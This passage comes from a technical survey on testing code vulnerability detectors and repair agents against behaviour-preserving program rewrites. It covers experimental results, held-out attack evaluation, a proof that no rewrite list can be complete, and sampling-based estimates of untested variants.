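which compares this distance with the average distance after removing one transformation. A value near 1 means that the list would reach about as far without any one of its entries. As the researchers added more implementations of the four common types, diversity fell quickly, and going from 12 to 16 implementations made almost no difference. With the new types it stayed high all the way to 20, so there is no sign that 20 types are enough. The measure depends on the detector and on a search that may miss the most distant programs. It also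 can't reveal a kind of rewrite that nobody has put on the list.

### One rewrite, three datasets

A result for one transformation may not carry over even to a different set of programs. *LLMxCPG* presents a detector that uses one language model to pick out the relevant parts of the code and another to classify them. It applied the same rewrites to three collections of C code: FormAI, which is synthetic, and PrimeVul and SVEN, which come from real projects. The table gives the detector's accuracy.

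| Rewrite | FormAI | PrimeVul | SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Rename the parameters | 81.5% | 73.8% | 55.5% |
| Insert code that never runs | 80.7% | 66.5% | 62.2% |
| Move the body into a separate function | 83.6% | 67.5% | 62.2% |

Inserting code that never runs lowered accuracy by 6 points on PrimeVul and raised it by 2 on SVEN. Renaming parameters lowered accuracy on SVEN and slightly raised it on PrimeVul. Some of these changes could be due to chance. The PrimeVul scores are consistent with a test set of only 80 functions, where each function accounts for 1.25 points of accuracy.

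The inserted code probably affected accuracy differently on the two datasets because the detector uses a different cut-off for each. On SVEN, the cut-off was so low that the detector flagged most functions, including many safe ones. An edit that makes code look less suspicious then removes false alarms as well as correct detections, so accuracy can rise. On PrimeVul, the detector raised no false alarms, so the same edit could only lower accuracy.

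The rise in accuracy on SVEN would not reassure a defender, because the detector caught 95% of the vulnerable functions before the dead code was added and 63% afterward. An attacker who wants to hide a flaw cares only about this detection rate, which fell on both datasets.

### The case against a fixed list

Some researchers think evaluators should keep some transformations out of development and use them only for testing, or let attackers submit anything they like, instead of trying to write better lists of transformations. Their best argument is that developers will train on any public list, so a good score may mean only that the classifier has learned the transformations on it.

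*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) shows that a classifier can score well against fixed attacks without getting any better at recognizing what is in a picture. The paper sets three attacks as a warm-up for a contest between attackers and defenders of image classifiers, then describes a defence, only a few lines long, that completely stops two of them. The defence adds random noise to each image and rounds the classifier's output to 0 or 1. The noise keeps shifting the boundary between two labels, which stops an attack that works by moving along that boundary. The rounding hides how the output responds to small changes in the image, which the other attack needs to measure.

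Training on a list of transformations can have a similar effect even when nobody intends to cheat. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme tested this with six vulnerability detectors and 11 transformations. They applied one transformation to the training code and the same or a different one to the test code, covering every pair.

With ordinary training, transforming the test code lowered accuracy by an average of 2.5 points on one dataset and F1 by 4.3 points on another. Training on the same transformation recovered 69% and 66% of these losses. After training on a different transformation, the losses were 30% and 78% larger than with ordinary training. The increase was less than a point on the first dataset and about three points on the second, so the evidence that this training failed to help is stronger than the evidence that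 it did harm.

Hooda and colleagues found slightly more transfer. Training CodeBERT on strong implementations of the four common types made it more robust to weaker implementations of those types, but only slightly more robust to the 20 new types.

### Holding some transformations out

The idea of testing on attacks that developers haven't trained against has a longer history in image classification. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, reserved six attacks for testing, including simulated fog and snow, and asked developers not to train on them. For each attack $A$, they compared a network's accuracy with the best accuracy they could get by training a network against that very attack:

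$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the network's accuracy, $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the accuracy of the specially trained network, and $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_6$ are six strengths of the attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained on the attack.

An ordinary network averaged 14.0 over the six reserved attacks. Training against small changes to every pixel raised this average to 42.3. Making the training changes eight times larger raised the network's score against pixel changes from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered its average on the reserved attacks to 31.8. A developer who compared the two trained networks only on pixel changes would therefore have chosen the one that did worse on the reserved attacks.

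*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) applies the same approach to text, training a spam classifier on two kinds of attack and testing it on seven others. The classifier's robustness carried over to the five that work much like the training attacks, for example by deleting or swapping characters. It carried over much less well to the other two, which change how the text is encoded, for example by replacing letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet.

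The main weakness of this method is that the score depends on how closely the held-out transformations resemble the ones used in training. An evaluator who had held out only the five similar attacks would have concluded that robustness generalizes well. Holding transformations out makes it harder to train a classifier specifically for the test, but the evaluator still has to choose which transformations to include.

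The gap can be very large when the held-out inputs are new attacks rather than rewrites of old ones. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports on classifiers that look for attacks in network traffic. One kept a worst-case detection rate of 94.6% under limited changes to traffic from known attacks, but detected only 22.8% of the traffic from attack families left out of its training. The study recommends reporting the two results separately, which seems right because the first measures robustness to variants of known attacks and the second measures detection of new kinds of attack.

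### Letting attackers search freely

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest with no list of permitted transformations. A classifier would have to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers with full access to its code could submit any image. The classifier could decline to answer on at most 20% of a set of ordinary images, and a single confident mistake would count as a defeat. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

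The full contest may never have taken place. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's page on a software index, reports that as of April 2020 a submission had reached 100% against every warm-up attack, and the organizers were checking it and preparing to launch the contest. The code last changed that September. Developers therefore appear to have successfully defended against the fixed list of attacks in under two years, but there is no result for the winning classifier against a free search.

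Even a successful defence would have been hard to interpret. If nobody breaks a classifier in 90 days, that shows only that the people who tried didn't find a failure, perhaps because they used the wrong methods or the prize was too small. *NatGVD* illustrates how much the method matters. When its attack could apply one rule at one place in the code, it succeeded against the vulnerability detector ReVeal 39% of the time and against LineVul 1.8% of the time. Allowing more places and combinations of rules raised these rates to 53% and 2.1%. The attack was designed for detectors that represent code as a graph, which LineVul doesn't do, so a search designed for LineVul might succeed much more often.

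A free search also needs rules about what counts as a success. Brown and colleagues would have at least three people examine each image, and would reject it unless all of them were certain of the answer. Defenders could appeal. The bird or bicycle also had to fill at least half of the image, with no part hidden or cut off, and it couldn't be a drawing or a toy. The "unrestricted" contest therefore had a declared set, specified by a test on the finished input instead of a list of permitted edits.

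That approach would suit a sentiment classifier, since three readers can usually agree on whether a review is positive. It would work less well for a vulnerability detector. Risse and Böhme manually checked 100 functions labeled vulnerable in a popular dataset. They found a vulnerability in 68 and none in 23, and couldn't decide about the other 9 after ten minutes on each. If an attacker submitted a new function and the detector classified it as safe, judges might not be able to tell whether the detector was wrong. An attacker who starts from a function with a known flaw and applies a transformation with a stated condition largely avoids this problem, because the judges have to check only the edit.

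The two approaches can also be combined. Under the contest's rules, attackers could search wherever they liked, and a new defence could enter only if it withstood every attack already submitted. Each successful attack would therefore become a test for later classifiers.

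## Why no list of program rewrites can be proved complete

Evaluators keep finding new failures by adding transformations to their lists, but no list can be complete for programs in a general-purpose language. For any list of sound rewrites that a computer can apply, there are two programs that behave identically on every input, yet no sequence of rewrites from the list turns one into the other.

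### The proof

The proof uses the concept of a recursively enumerable set, from the theory of computation. A set is recursively enumerable if some procedure eventually lists every member and never lists anything else. The procedure may run forever, so someone waiting for a particular item can't tell whether it will appear later or never.

The programs that halt form such a set, if each program comes with a fixed input. A computer can run the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, printing each program when it halts.

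No procedure can list the programs that never halt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* gives Turing's argument, roughly as follows. If some procedure listed every program that runs forever when its input is its own text, we could write a program D that takes the text of a program, searches the list for that program, and halts if it finds it. Given its own text, D would halt exactly when it is on the list, which is exactly when it runs forever on that text. This is a contradiction, so no such procedure exists.

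To get from halting to equivalence, take any program M with a fixed input and write a function that simulates it:

```python
def p(n):
    state = start()              # M before its first step
    for _ in range(n):
        state = step(state)      # run M for one more step
    return 1 if halted(state) else 0
```

This function runs M for `n` steps and returns 1 if M has halted by then. It always terminates, because its loop runs exactly `n` times. If M never halts, `p` returns 0 for every `n`, just like a function `zero` that ignores its input and returns 0. If M halts after 1,000 steps, `p(1000)` is 1 and the two functions differ. So

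$$p \approx \mathrm{zero} \iff M \text{ never halts}.$$

If some procedure listed every pair of equivalent programs, we could pick out the pairs that contain `zero` and a simulator like `p`, and print the program M that each simulator runs. That would list every program that never halts, which is impossible. The set of equivalent pairs is therefore not recursively enumerable.

But the pairs that a list of rewrites connects are recursively enumerable. A computer can apply every rewrite at every possible place in every program, do the same to the results, and print each pair it connects, gradually raising its limits on program length and number of steps. If the rewrites are sound, every pair it prints is equivalent. It can't print all the equivalent pairs, so the list misses some. It misses infinitely many, because we could complete a list that missed only finitely many by adding each missing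 pair as a new rewrite.

The same argument applies to vulnerability labels. Suppose a C version of `p` writes past the end of an array if M has halted. This function is safe exactly when M never halts, so no procedure can list all the safe functions. Therefore, no list of sound label-preserving rewrites can reach every safe function from one known to be safe, even if the rewrites may change what the function does.

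### Attempts to escape the argument

Adding rules doesn't help, because the proof holds for any number of them, even an infinite list, provided that a program generates it.

For any sound list, we can construct a pair of equivalent programs that it misses. Let M search for a sequence of rewrites that turns M's own simulator `p` into `zero`, and halt if it finds one. (A standard result lets a program refer to its own text.) If the search succeeded, M would halt and `p` would differ from `zero`, so the list would have connected two programs that aren't equivalent. A sound list can't do that, so M searches forever. `p` is therefore equivalent to `zero`, but no sequence of rewrites connects them. If we add this pair to the list, the new list misses another pair for the same reason.

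An evaluator could instead accept any equivalence provable in a fixed formal system, such as the usual axioms of set theory, which would cover far more than any catalogue of edits. But a computer can list everything such a system proves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it can go through all strings of characters in order of length, check whether each is a valid proof, and record the last line of each one that is. The provable equivalences are therefore recursively enumerable too, so a system that proves only true ones must miss some. Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem establishes a similar limit for statements about whole numbers.

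Two kinds of list can be complete, but neither is useful. The first doesn't have to be sound, so it needs only one rule, which replaces any program with any other. The second allows rules with infinitely many conditions. For programs that always terminate, one such rule is "if P and Q agree on input 0, on input 1, on input 2, and so on forever, replace P with Q". This rule is sound, but nobody could finish checking that it applies. *Infinitary Axiomatization of the Equational Theory of Context-Free Languages* (2013) includes a rule of this kind in its complete system for context-free grammars, which are commonly used to define the syntax of programming languages. The equivalent pairs of grammars aren't recursively enumerable either, so no ordinary list could be complete for them.

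### Why testing can only refute equivalence

If two programs always terminate, a single input on which their outputs differ proves that they aren't equivalent. A computer that tries every input in turn will eventually find such an input if one exists, so the non-equivalent pairs are recursively enumerable.

No finite number of tests can establish that two programs are equivalent. Even if an evaluator finds that `p` and `zero` agree on every input up to a billion, M might halt at step one billion and one, and the two functions would then differ.

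The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a hard-to-predict program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. It looks for positive whole numbers with $a^k + b^k = c^k$ for some $k$ above 2, and halts if it finds any. For over three centuries, nobody could have said whether replacing this program's simulator with `return 0` would preserve the simulator's semantics. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it would. Whether a rewrite is sound can therefore depend on a deep mathematical result, even when both programs are a few lines long.

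If programs may run forever, even testing two programs that differ can fail to show that they do. Suppose P returns 5 on some input and Q never returns anything. The two aren't equivalent, but however long an evaluator runs Q, the run can't show that Q will never return 5.

### Restricted languages with complete rules

The proof requires a language in which `p` can simulate any program for any number of steps. Weaker languages can have a complete set of rewrite rules, but each of these languages lacks something that ordinary code relies on.

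The simplest case is a program without loops or recursion that works on fixed-size integers, such as the function `put`. Its numbers `i` and `n` usually have 64 bits each, which allows $2^{128}$ combinations, so the table of everything it can do is finite. A complete set of rules could expand each program into its table, since equivalent programs have the same table. Solvers can often compare such programs without writing out the table. This class excludes any program that has to process data of unlimited length.

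Boolean formulas, such as the conditions in `if` statements, work similarly. The laws of Boolean algebra, such as the one that turns `!(a && b)` into `!a || !b`, can expand any formula into a list of the combinations of true and false that satisfy it. These laws are complete, but the list can be very long, since 30 variables have about a billion combinations. The laws also include no arithmetic, so they treat `i > n` and `n < i` as unrelated variables.

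Even a long list of rewrite rules for a simple language may be incomplete. *Self-Supervised Learning to Prove Equivalence Between Straight-Line Programs via Rewrite Rules* (Kommrusch, Monperrus and Pouchet, 2021) uses 86 rules for programs without loops or branches. A neural network proposes a sequence of rewrites that turns one program into another, and a checker confirms that each step is valid. The network found a valid sequence for 97% of 10,000 equivalent pairs. When it finds none, the system reports the programs as non-equivalent, but the network may have missed a sequence or the list may lack a necessary rule.

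*Equivalence of Dataflow Graphs via Rewrite Rules Using a Graph-to-Sequence Neural Model* (Kommrusch, Barollet and Pouchet, 2020) describes a neural network that used over 100 rewrite rules and solved 96% of its 10,000 test pairs. Kommrusch et al. generated the equivalent pairs by applying those same rules, so a sequence of rules connecting each pair always existed. The 96% therefore measures how well the network finds such sequences, not whether the rules are complete.

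### Complete rules for control flow

Completeness is sometimes possible even for programs with loops. *Kleene Algebra* (Kappé, Silva and Wagemaker, 2025) uses regular expressions, best known as search patterns, as outlines of programs. Each letter stands for an action. The expression $ab$ means "do $a$, then $b$", $a + b$ means "do either one", and $a^*$ means "do $a$ any number of times, including zero". Two expressions are equivalent if they allow the same sequences of actions. For example, $(a+b)^* = a^*(ba^*)^*$.

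An algorithm can decide whether two regular expressions are equivalent by converting them into machines with a fixed number of states. Even so, a finite set of equations isn't enough to derive every equivalence. *The Equational Theory of Rational String-to-String Functions* (2026) recounts that Redko proved this in 1964, and that Kozen later found a complete system with a finite set of equations and two conditional rules. Write $x \le y$ if $y$ allows every sequence that $x$ does. One of the conditional rules is then

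$$ab \le b \ \Rightarrow\ a^*b \le b.$$

If doing $a$ once before $b$ adds no new sequences, then doing $a$ any number of times before $b$ adds none either. The "if" clause works like an applicability condition in a catalogue, and the list can't be both finite and complete without such conditions.

Kleene algebra with tests adds true-or-false conditions, which are enough to express `if` and `while`. Kappé (2025), in *On Propositional Program Equivalence (extended abstract)*, uses it to compare two ways of visiting every node in a tree. Their outlines are:

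```c
/* three loops */
e;
while (b) f;
while (c) {
    g;
    while (b) f;
}

/* one loop */
e;
while (b || c) {
    if (b) f; else g;
}
```

The two versions perform the same actions in the same order whatever `e`, `f` and `g` do, as long as none of them contains a statement such as `break`. In both, `f` runs whenever `b` is true, and `g` runs only when `b` is false and `c` is true. The rules of Kleene algebra with tests can prove this and every other equivalence of the same kind. Deciding equivalence is PSPACE-complete in general. For programs built only from sequences, `if` and `while`, *Guarded Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2019) gives a method that runs in nearly linear time, but only if the number of different tests is fixed.

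An evaluator could use these rules to specify a set containing every rearrangement of a function's control flow that is valid whatever its actions do. The set would leave out any rewrite that depends on what an action or a test means. For example, the rules can't show that `x = 1; x = 2;` does the same as `x = 2;`, or that renaming a variable is harmless. According to *Algebras for Deterministic Computation Are Inherently Incomplete* (ten Cate and Kappé, 2024), this is why the method doesn't contradict the general theorem. These programs have no data to work on, so they can't simulate an arbitrary machine.

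The guarded version also excludes `break`, which would make a useful law false. Without `break`, `while (b) e` is equivalent to `if (b) { e; while (b) e }`. If `e` contains a `break`, the first copy of `e` is outside the loop that the `break` was meant to end. Ten Cate and Kappé prove that no finite set of control-flow operations of this general kind can express all deterministic control flow, so adding more constructs can't fill every gap.

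Completeness can fail again if the rules also allow programmers to reorder independent statements, one of the most common transformations in catalogues. Consider these statements:

```c
x = x + 1;    /* a */
y = y + 1;    /* b */
x = x * 2;    /* c */
```

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Kleene Algebra with Transitive Commutativity Conditions*, prove that equivalence under the rules of Kleene algebra and a set of permitted swaps is decidable only if any two actions that can both swap with a third can also swap with each other. Three ordinary assignments are enough to break this condition. Statement `b` can swap with either `a` or `c`, but `a` and `c` can't swap with each other.

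Azevedo de Amorim, Zhang and Gaboardi (2024) point out in *Kleene algebra with commutativity conditions is undecidable* that, with some sets of permitted swaps, some true equivalences between regular expressions don't follow from the rules of Kleene algebra. Listing all the true equivalences is as hard as listing all the programs that never halt, which no computer can do. But a computer can list everything that follows from the rules, because there are finitely many of them. This is the same argument as for general programs, but in a language without variables.

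### Equality saturation

Even if an evaluator accepts an incomplete list, it can be hard to determine which programs its rewrites connect. The rewrites can be applied in a huge number of sequences, and applying one may remove code that another needs. Equality saturation avoids choosing an order by keeping every form it finds. It stores them in an e-graph, which groups equivalent expressions into classes and lets larger expressions share their parts.

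Here is a version of an example from Suciu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Semantic foundations of equality saturation*. Start with the C expression

```c
((a & a) & (a & a)) & ((a & a) & (a & a))
```

and the rule that `x & x` may become `x | x`, which is sound because both equal `x`. Each of the seven operators can be either `&` or `|`, which makes $2^7 = 128$ expressions. The e-graph needs only four classes. The first contains `a`, and each of the others contains two entries, which combine the previous class with itself using `&` or `|`. Seven entries therefore represent all 128 expressions.

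Saturation repeatedly applies the rules, adding each new form to the same class as the old one, until no rule adds anything new. If it stops after using every rule in both directions, and no rule drops a variable, it has found every form that the rules can reach from the original. Choosing the shortest form, with a fixed way to break ties, would then give the exact normal form that normalize-and-predict requires. But it would be exact only for the listed rules, because saturation can't find an equivalence that they don't imply.

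Saturation may also never stop. For example, the rule that turns `x * y` into `x * (y + 1) - x` is sound, but if it is used alone, each application creates a new product, which the rule then expands again. The rule that turns `x` into `x + 0` is also sound and produces infinitely many expressions, but saturation still stops because the e-graph can record that a class contains itself plus zero.

Suciu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always predict whether saturation will stop, even for a single starting expression. They encode the steps of an arbitrary machine as rewrites, so predicting whether saturation stops would solve the halting problem. They also give a condition, weak term acyclicity, that guarantees saturation will stop and that a computer can check from the rules alone. An evaluator can therefore choose rules for which saturation is certain to stop, but may have to leave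 out useful rules that don't meet the condition.

### Whether the missed pairs matter

A reasonable objection is that nobody writes programs like `p`. The theorem guarantees that every list misses something, but the pairs in the proof simulate machines that search for proofs about themselves. A list could miss infinitely many such pairs and still include every rewrite a programmer will ever make.

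The proof also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. If memory is limited, a program has finitely many states, so equivalence is decidable in principle. This has little practical value, since a single kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, but it means that on a real computer the obstacle is the amount of computation required, not logical impossibility.

The objection is right that the theorem rules out a general proof of completeness without showing that any particular list misses something important. The evidence for important gaps comes from experiments and from the lists themselves. For example, the catalogue of 51 operators excludes everyday changes.

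The objection is weaker when an attacker chooses the rewrite, because the attacker can look for equivalences that defenders' tools can't prove. In a language with unlimited integers, the condition `x**3 + y**3 == z**3` is never true for positive integers, by Fermat's last theorem. An attacker could use it as an opaque predicate, placing misleading code behind it that never runs. A defender can add this condition to the list, but the attacker can then use another theorem.

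An evaluator who claims that a list misses no important rewrites therefore needs evidence about the programs people write and the rewrites attackers use. The claim may well be true for a narrow purpose, such as recognizing student solutions to one exercise, but the evaluator can't derive it from the list alone.

### Why text has no such theorem

The theorem about programs depends on an exact definition of equivalence, but sameness of meaning in text is a matter of degree. The claim that a list of paraphrase rules is complete is therefore not yet precise enough to prove or refute.

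For reviews, the obstacle is that nobody has an exact definition of when two of them mean the same, not that the question is uncomputable. If reviews can have at most twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ possible reviews, so for any exact definition, a finite table could in principle record which ones mean the same. Without a definition, even someone with unlimited time couldn't fill in the table.

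We could define two reviews as the same if their translations into first-order logic, a formal language with words such as "every", "some" and "not", were logically equivalent. Text would then be easier than programs in one respect, because a computer could eventually list every equivalent pair of translations. This follows from Gödel's 1930 proof that first-order logic has a complete set of proof rules.

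Translation would then be the difficult part. To handle "it left me cold", a translator has to know that the reviewer is describing boredom and not the temperature of the cinema. The translator can't use the rules of logic to check that choice, and even a complete set of rules for the translations would miss a paraphrase if the translator misread either sentence.

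## Estimating how much of the space is untested

An evaluator who can't prove that a list of rewrites is complete can still take random samples. Testing a random sample of variants from a declared set gives an upper bound on the classifier's plausible failure rate across that set. Sampling rewrites from elsewhere, such as the edits that Zhu and colleagues mined from real projects, can show how often people make kinds of edits that nobody has listed. Each result applies only to the source sampled, so the evaluator has to specify that source as carefully as the declared set.

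### A language for drawing variants

An average over variants depends on the rule for drawing them. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, by Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, presents the Variant Distribution Language (VDL) for writing such rules. A VDL program takes a repository, the collection of files that make up a software project, and returns a randomly rewritten copy. The program can draw random numbers, pick random items from a list, and use conditions and loops, but only the `rewrite` instruction changes code.

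The program they used works roughly like this, leaving out a branch for two special transformations:

```
T ~ choose(3, catalogue)
for t in T do
    p ~ unif(0, 1)
    F ~ scan(p)
    edit(t, F, 0.7)
```

The symbol `~` means "draw at random". The first line picks three of the 14 transformations in the catalogue. For each one, the program draws a number `p` between 0 and 1. The shorthand `scan` always includes the files that need fixing and adds each remaining source file with probability `p`, so the edits may touch a few files or nearly all of them. In each chosen file, `edit` then calls `rewrite` on a random 70% of the places where the transformation applies.

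The two special transformations insert code that has no effect but contains words from the bug report, so anyone who searches the project for those words also finds the decoy code.

A small change to the program changes what the test measures. For example, an evaluator could rewrite only the surrounding code, leaving the files that need fixing untouched, to find out whether that alone does any harm. Mahmud and colleagues describe several such alternatives but ran only the program above.

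### Why the variants keep the original behaviour

Mahmud and colleagues prove that if the 14 transformations are sound, every variant a valid VDL program can produce behaves like the original on every input and keeps the same test files. The proof follows the structure of the program. Only `rewrite` can change the repository. It never changes the tests, and it preserves behaviour because the transformations are assumed to be sound. The random choices, conditions and loops only determine which rewrites happen and in what order. Each copy of the repository is therefore equivalent to the one before it, so the final variant is equivalent to the original.

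The difficulty is in assuming that every edit preserves the program's behaviour. A single variant can contain thousands of edits, so a rule that fails only in rare cases will probably fail somewhere in it. One transformation replaces a Python `for` loop with a `while` loop that calls the built-in function `next`. This would fail if the project has defined its own `next`, so the tool skips the loop in that case. Even adding an unused variable can change behaviour if the function around it lists its own local variables.

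To test the assumption, Mahmud and colleagues applied each transformation at every possible location in three projects. All of the roughly 43,000 tests gave the same outcome as before. They also ran each task's tests on every variant. These checks can miss differences that no test covers, so the guarantee is only as strong as the evidence for the 14 transformations.

### An experiment on repair agents

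The experiment tested agents that repair software, not classifiers. An agent's actions are partly random, so it may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. Let $p(C)$ be the probability that it succeeds on a copy $C$ of the repository, $C_0$ the original, and $D(g)$ the distribution of variants that program $g$ produces. The degradation is

$$\Delta(g) = p(C_0) - \mathbb{E}_{C \sim D(g)}\,[\,p(C)\,],$$

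the success rate on the original minus the average success rate on the variants. For a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, $p(C)$ is 0 or 1, and the second term is simply average accuracy over the variants.

An evaluator who can afford $R$ runs has to choose between testing many variants once and testing fewer variants repeatedly. With $K$ runs per variant, the variance of the estimated average is

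$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the success rate differs between variants and $\nu$ measures the randomness of a single run. Raising $K$ can only make the estimate worse, so it is best to use a new variant for every run.

Each agent combined one of four language models with one of two scaffolds (mini-SWE agent or OpenCode), which are programs that let a model read files and run commands. The 54 tasks came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, so there were 16 configurations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Each agent attempted each task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 variants, for 17,280 runs in total.

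The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, by up to 6.7 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant at the 95% level in six of them. If the rewrites had no effect, we would expect fewer than one significant drop in 16, so they probably had a small effect. The effect was also uneven across tasks, with three tasks accounting for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point drop.

The ranking of models by robustness depended on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B was the most robust of the four models with mini-SWE agent, losing 0.2 points, and the least robust with OpenCode, losing 5.2 points. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop in the study with mini-SWE agent but the smallest of the four models with OpenCode. A robustness figure that didn't specify the scaffold would therefore have been misleading.

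Some of the agents' mistakes are easy to explain. In one run, Opus searched for a word from the bug report and was misled by decoys containing it. In another, MiniMax M2.5 found the rewrites in the project's history and undid them all before making its fix. Agents did this often enough that the researchers limited the number of files with decoys, so the test leaves out the most heavily disguised variants.

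### How precise the averages are

The significance results use approximate intervals. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds for any sample size. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true average is no lower than the observed average minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of independent runs. With 20 variants of one task and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 27 points. Even for the average degradation over all the tasks in a benchmark, the corresponding margin is 7 to 8 points, which is more than the largest drop. By this stricter standard, the experiment did not establish a drop in any configuration.

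Classifiers take much less compute to run than agents, so evaluators can test more variants and sampling error is a smaller problem. An evaluator who ran a vulnerability detector on 10,000 variants of `put` would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points. But the resulting average would still apply only to the distribution from which those variants were sampled.

### From the average to an attacker

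Suppose the detector correctly labels 300 random variants of `put`. If it fails on a share $q$ of variants from the distribution, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ draws is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $q$ gives an upper limit on $q$ of about $3/n$, or 1% for 300 draws. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a complication is impossible because they have never seen it.

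A failure rate of 1% still leaves room for an attacker who can test variants against the detector. The chance of finding at least one failure in $m$ random attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^m,$$

which for $q = 1\%$ and 100 attempts is 63%. After 300 attempts it is 95%. If every function in the test set had this failure rate, the detector's average accuracy would be 99% and its worst-case accuracy would be zero.

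More sampling helps, but the evaluator has to test far more variants than the attacker. To keep the attacker's chance of success in 100 attempts below 5%, the failure rate has to be about 0.05% or less. To confirm that with 95% confidence, the evaluator has to test about 5,800 variants without finding a failure, or 58 for each attempt the attacker can make.

Those figures assume an attacker who draws from the same distribution as the evaluator and doesn't learn from failed attempts. Suppose the declared distribution renames `n` to one of 100,000 names, and the detector fails only when the new name is `checked_len`. A sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including that name. An attacker who guesses that reassuring names work best might try it within minutes. Mahmud and colleagues therefore treat their averages as lower bounds on the damage an adversary could do by choosing among the same variants.

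### The chance that the next rewrite is new

Sampling from a declared set can't reveal a kind of rewrite that the set lacks. For that, an evaluator needs a source that doesn't depend on the list, such as a large collection of recorded code changes. The evaluator draws rewrites from it at random, sorts them into kinds, and counts how often each kind appears. Here is an invented sample of 500:

| Times the kind appeared | Kinds | Rewrites |
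|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 or more | 26 | 406 |
| Total | 70 | 500 |

The number of kinds that appeared exactly once gives an estimate of the chance that the next rewrite will be of a new kind. If we shuffle the 500 rewrites, the last one is of a new kind only if none of the other 499 is of the same kind, which means its kind appeared exactly once. That is true of 20 of the 500 rewrites, so the chance is 20/500, or 4%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed and I. J. Good published in 1953.

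The algebra gives the same answer. Let $p_j$ be the probability that a random rewrite is of kind $j$. After $n$ draws, the next rewrite is a first example of kind $j$ if all $n$ draws missed that kind and the next one hits it. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected share of unseen kinds, $U_n$:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_n] = \sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^n.$$

Now let $f_1$ be the number of kinds that appear exactly once in $n$ draws. Kind $j$ does so if one of the $n$ draws hits it and the other $n-1$ miss, so

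$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j n\,p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1} = \mathbb{E}[U_{n-1}].$$

The estimate $f_1/n$ is therefore exactly right on average for a sample of $n-1$ draws. *Forking* (2026), which applies the estimate to continuations of text, states the same identity. The identity requires only that the draws be independent and come from a fixed source, regardless of how many kinds exist or how common they are.

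A single estimate can still be well off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no more than

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

With 500 rewrites and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin of error is 23 percentage points, so if the estimate is 4%, the true untested share could be as high as 27%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 257,000 rewrites. The guarantee covers every possible source of rewrites, and the error is usually much smaller, but an evaluator shouldn't present 4% from 500 rewrites as a precise figure.

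### Fuzzing as a search for species

Software testing took the estimate from ecology. Ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to fuzzing, where each generated input takes some path through the program and the tester wants to know how many paths remain undiscovered.

Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helps to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

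Böhme ran a fuzzer on the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found no crashes, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours, 95 paths had appeared exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

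These figures also give an upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause a crash. We can count a path with a crash and the same path without one as separate species. If no input has crashed so far, every crashing species is still undiscovered, so the chance of hitting one can't exceed the chance of hitting any undiscovered species. The bound covers only errors that the testing tools can recognize and inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

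The same reasoning would apply to a robustness test in which a detector has given the right answer for every sampled rewrite. We can split each kind of rewrite in two, according to whether the detector fails. All the failing kinds are then unseen, so in the invented sample the chance that the next rewrite causes a failure is at most about 4%, apart from sampling error. The 3/500 rule gives a much lower limit of 0.6% from the same sample, but the Good–Turing figure also estimates how much of the source the evaluator has never tested in any form.

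Counts of rare species can also give a rough minimum for the total number. If $S$ species have appeared, $f_1$ of them once and $f_2$ of them twice, a formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates that there are at least

$$S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

For the invented sample, this is 70 + 400/20, or 90 kinds. An evaluator who had seen 70 kinds would still be missing at least 20, though those 20 together make up only about 4% of rewrites.

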